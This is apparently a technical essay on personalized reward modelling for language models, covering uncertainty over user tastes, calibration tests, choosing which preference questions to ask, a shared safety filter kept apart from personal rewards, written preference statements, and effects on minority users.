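A system that stores only a point estimate treats a user with five judgments like one with fifty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores a normal distribution for each user instead. A neural network turns each judgment into a distribution, and the method combines these, giving more weight to the more certain ones. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier methods on three benchmarks, but this does not show that the distributions have the right width. The combined variance also shrinks with every judgment, even when the judgments disagree, so it can't reveal a taste that changes from day to day.

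Developers can check intervals on simulated users with known tastes, where a 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. For real users, they can check whether people pick a response about 70% of the time when the predicted probability is 70%. Theoretical guarantees may be too loose to report. For example, Shenfeld and colleagues use a confidence set whose width grows exponentially with the number of features. This doesn't affect how they choose the next question, which depends only on the direction in which the set is widest.

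The system should ask about a direction when the answer could change which response it shows, even if another direction is more uncertain. Suppose b = 1 and the interval for a_u runs from −0.3 to 2.0. If the longer response is worse by three units, the system should show the shorter one for any a_u in that interval, so it doesn't need to ask. If the longer response is worse by 0.8 units, the decision depends on whether a_u is above 0.8, and another judgment could change it. The most useful pair to ask about then is one with a similar trade-off. Questions about a user's uncertain taste in code formatting can likewise wait until the user asks for code.

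A fixed questionnaire will often miss a user's important preferences when there are many possible ones. A *research overview* on one researcher's website describes tasks with 20 to 30 relevant preferences, of which each user cares about only two to four. With 25 preferences, three of them important, five randomly chosen questions miss all three about half the time. The same overview reports that when language models tried to ask users about their preferences, the resulting responses fit the user worse than generic ones in 29% of attempts. Developers therefore have to test the questioning as well, and a system should be able to keep the default after an uninformative answer.

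### Keep safety out of the personal sum

If a developer adds a safety penalty to a personalized reward, an overestimated preference can outweigh the penalty. A penalty of 5 prevents an unsafe response only if no personal gain exceeds 5, and separated data can produce estimates of any size. Dong and colleagues also found that personalization can reduce a reward model's accuracy on safety, which is another reason not to rely on the personalized model to prevent unsafe responses. Cai and colleagues suggest a separate safety model, shared by all users, that filters or constrains the output. The system would first discard responses that fail the filter, then rank the rest by personal reward.

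The filter also makes errors, and a search for the highest personal reward can select an unsafe response that the filter missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe and the filter misses 1% of these. One unsafe response then remains on average, and the system will show it if it has the highest personal reward. So the developer has to test the filter on the responses that the search selects using personalized rewards.

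Moving safety into the population model doesn't guarantee that it's accurate, because the shared judgments it depends on may also be unstable. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful. These stricter ratings aren't necessarily right, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

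### Asking people in words

A sentence such as "please keep answers short" is evidence about a_u that requires no choices between responses. The population model can include it in the same way as Mundlak's correction includes the average quality difference, by letting the average taste depend on what the user wrote. Suppose such statements explain a share R² of the variation in tastes. In the running example, a statement is then worth as much as

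8 R² / (1 − R²)

judgments. If it explains 20% of the variation, it is worth two judgments, and if it explains half, it is worth eight. The link between statements and tastes is a shared parameter, so a developer can learn it from many users.

Evidence from other fields suggests that written descriptions of preferences help most when a user has little history. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared such descriptions with records of the items users had interacted with. Text gave much better predictions than the records for users with little history and stayed competitive as the history grew. The best predictions came from combining both sources with a table of features that a language model had extracted from the text. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) tested a related idea on seven datasets of choices, including travel and beer. On every dataset, before a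 user had made any choices, a starting distribution written by a language model with information about the user predicted better than an uninformed one.

What users say about their preferences can make a personalized reward more or less accurate, depending on how the system uses it. In *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, Eichelbeck et al. (2026) had a language model interview people looking for rental homes. Results were worse than with a shared starting point when the model set the weights directly, but pairwise accuracy was 25% better when it supplied a probability distribution. A system should therefore use a user's statements to shift its starting estimate, and let the user's later choices override that estimate.

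For AI responses, concrete requests seem to be more informative than general priorities. PRISM participants rated the importance of factuality at 89 out of 100 on average and helpfulness at 90, which leaves little room to distinguish between people. Chen and colleagues found that participants' written requests about length, even those from earlier conversations, predicted how much weight they gave to length, while their relative priorities among such attributes did not. Still, the gain of 0.13 points shows that a real association may add little to predictive accuracy.

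Describing a reward in words can also help users correct it. Two responses usually differ in many ways, so a choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) addresses this by describing the inferred preferences in ordinary language that people can edit. A user who reads "you prefer long answers" might explain that they chose the longer answers for their better examples.

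### Does the default neglect minorities?

A cautious rule about when to adapt disadvantages minority users. The population reward fits them worst, and if a developer falls back on it whenever the evidence is weak, they will also wait longest for something better. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) raises the same concern about single reward models and proposes dialogues in which users criticize an AI agent's behavior and work out what they want from it.

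Testing only the average gain can make this worse. Suppose personalization improves accuracy by eight points for 10% of users and reduces it by half a point for everyone else. The average gain is only 0.35 points, which a test would probably miss, so the developer would keep the default for everybody. Similarly, an interval's average coverage can hide poor coverage for some users. After five judgments, an interval that contains the true taste for 95% of all users contains it only 68% of the time for users like the earlier one, who has a_u = −1 in a population with an average taste of 0.5.

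Abandoning the default would not solve the problem, since an unshrunk estimate from five judgments is also unreliable for unusual users. A developer can reduce the harm to them by using later judgments to measure the gain separately for users whose early judgments or written requests differ from the majority. The developer can also use the first few questions to cover the tastes on which a minority differs most from everyone else. A user who asks for short answers should get them at once, within the safety limits, without first having to show that preference through repeated choices.
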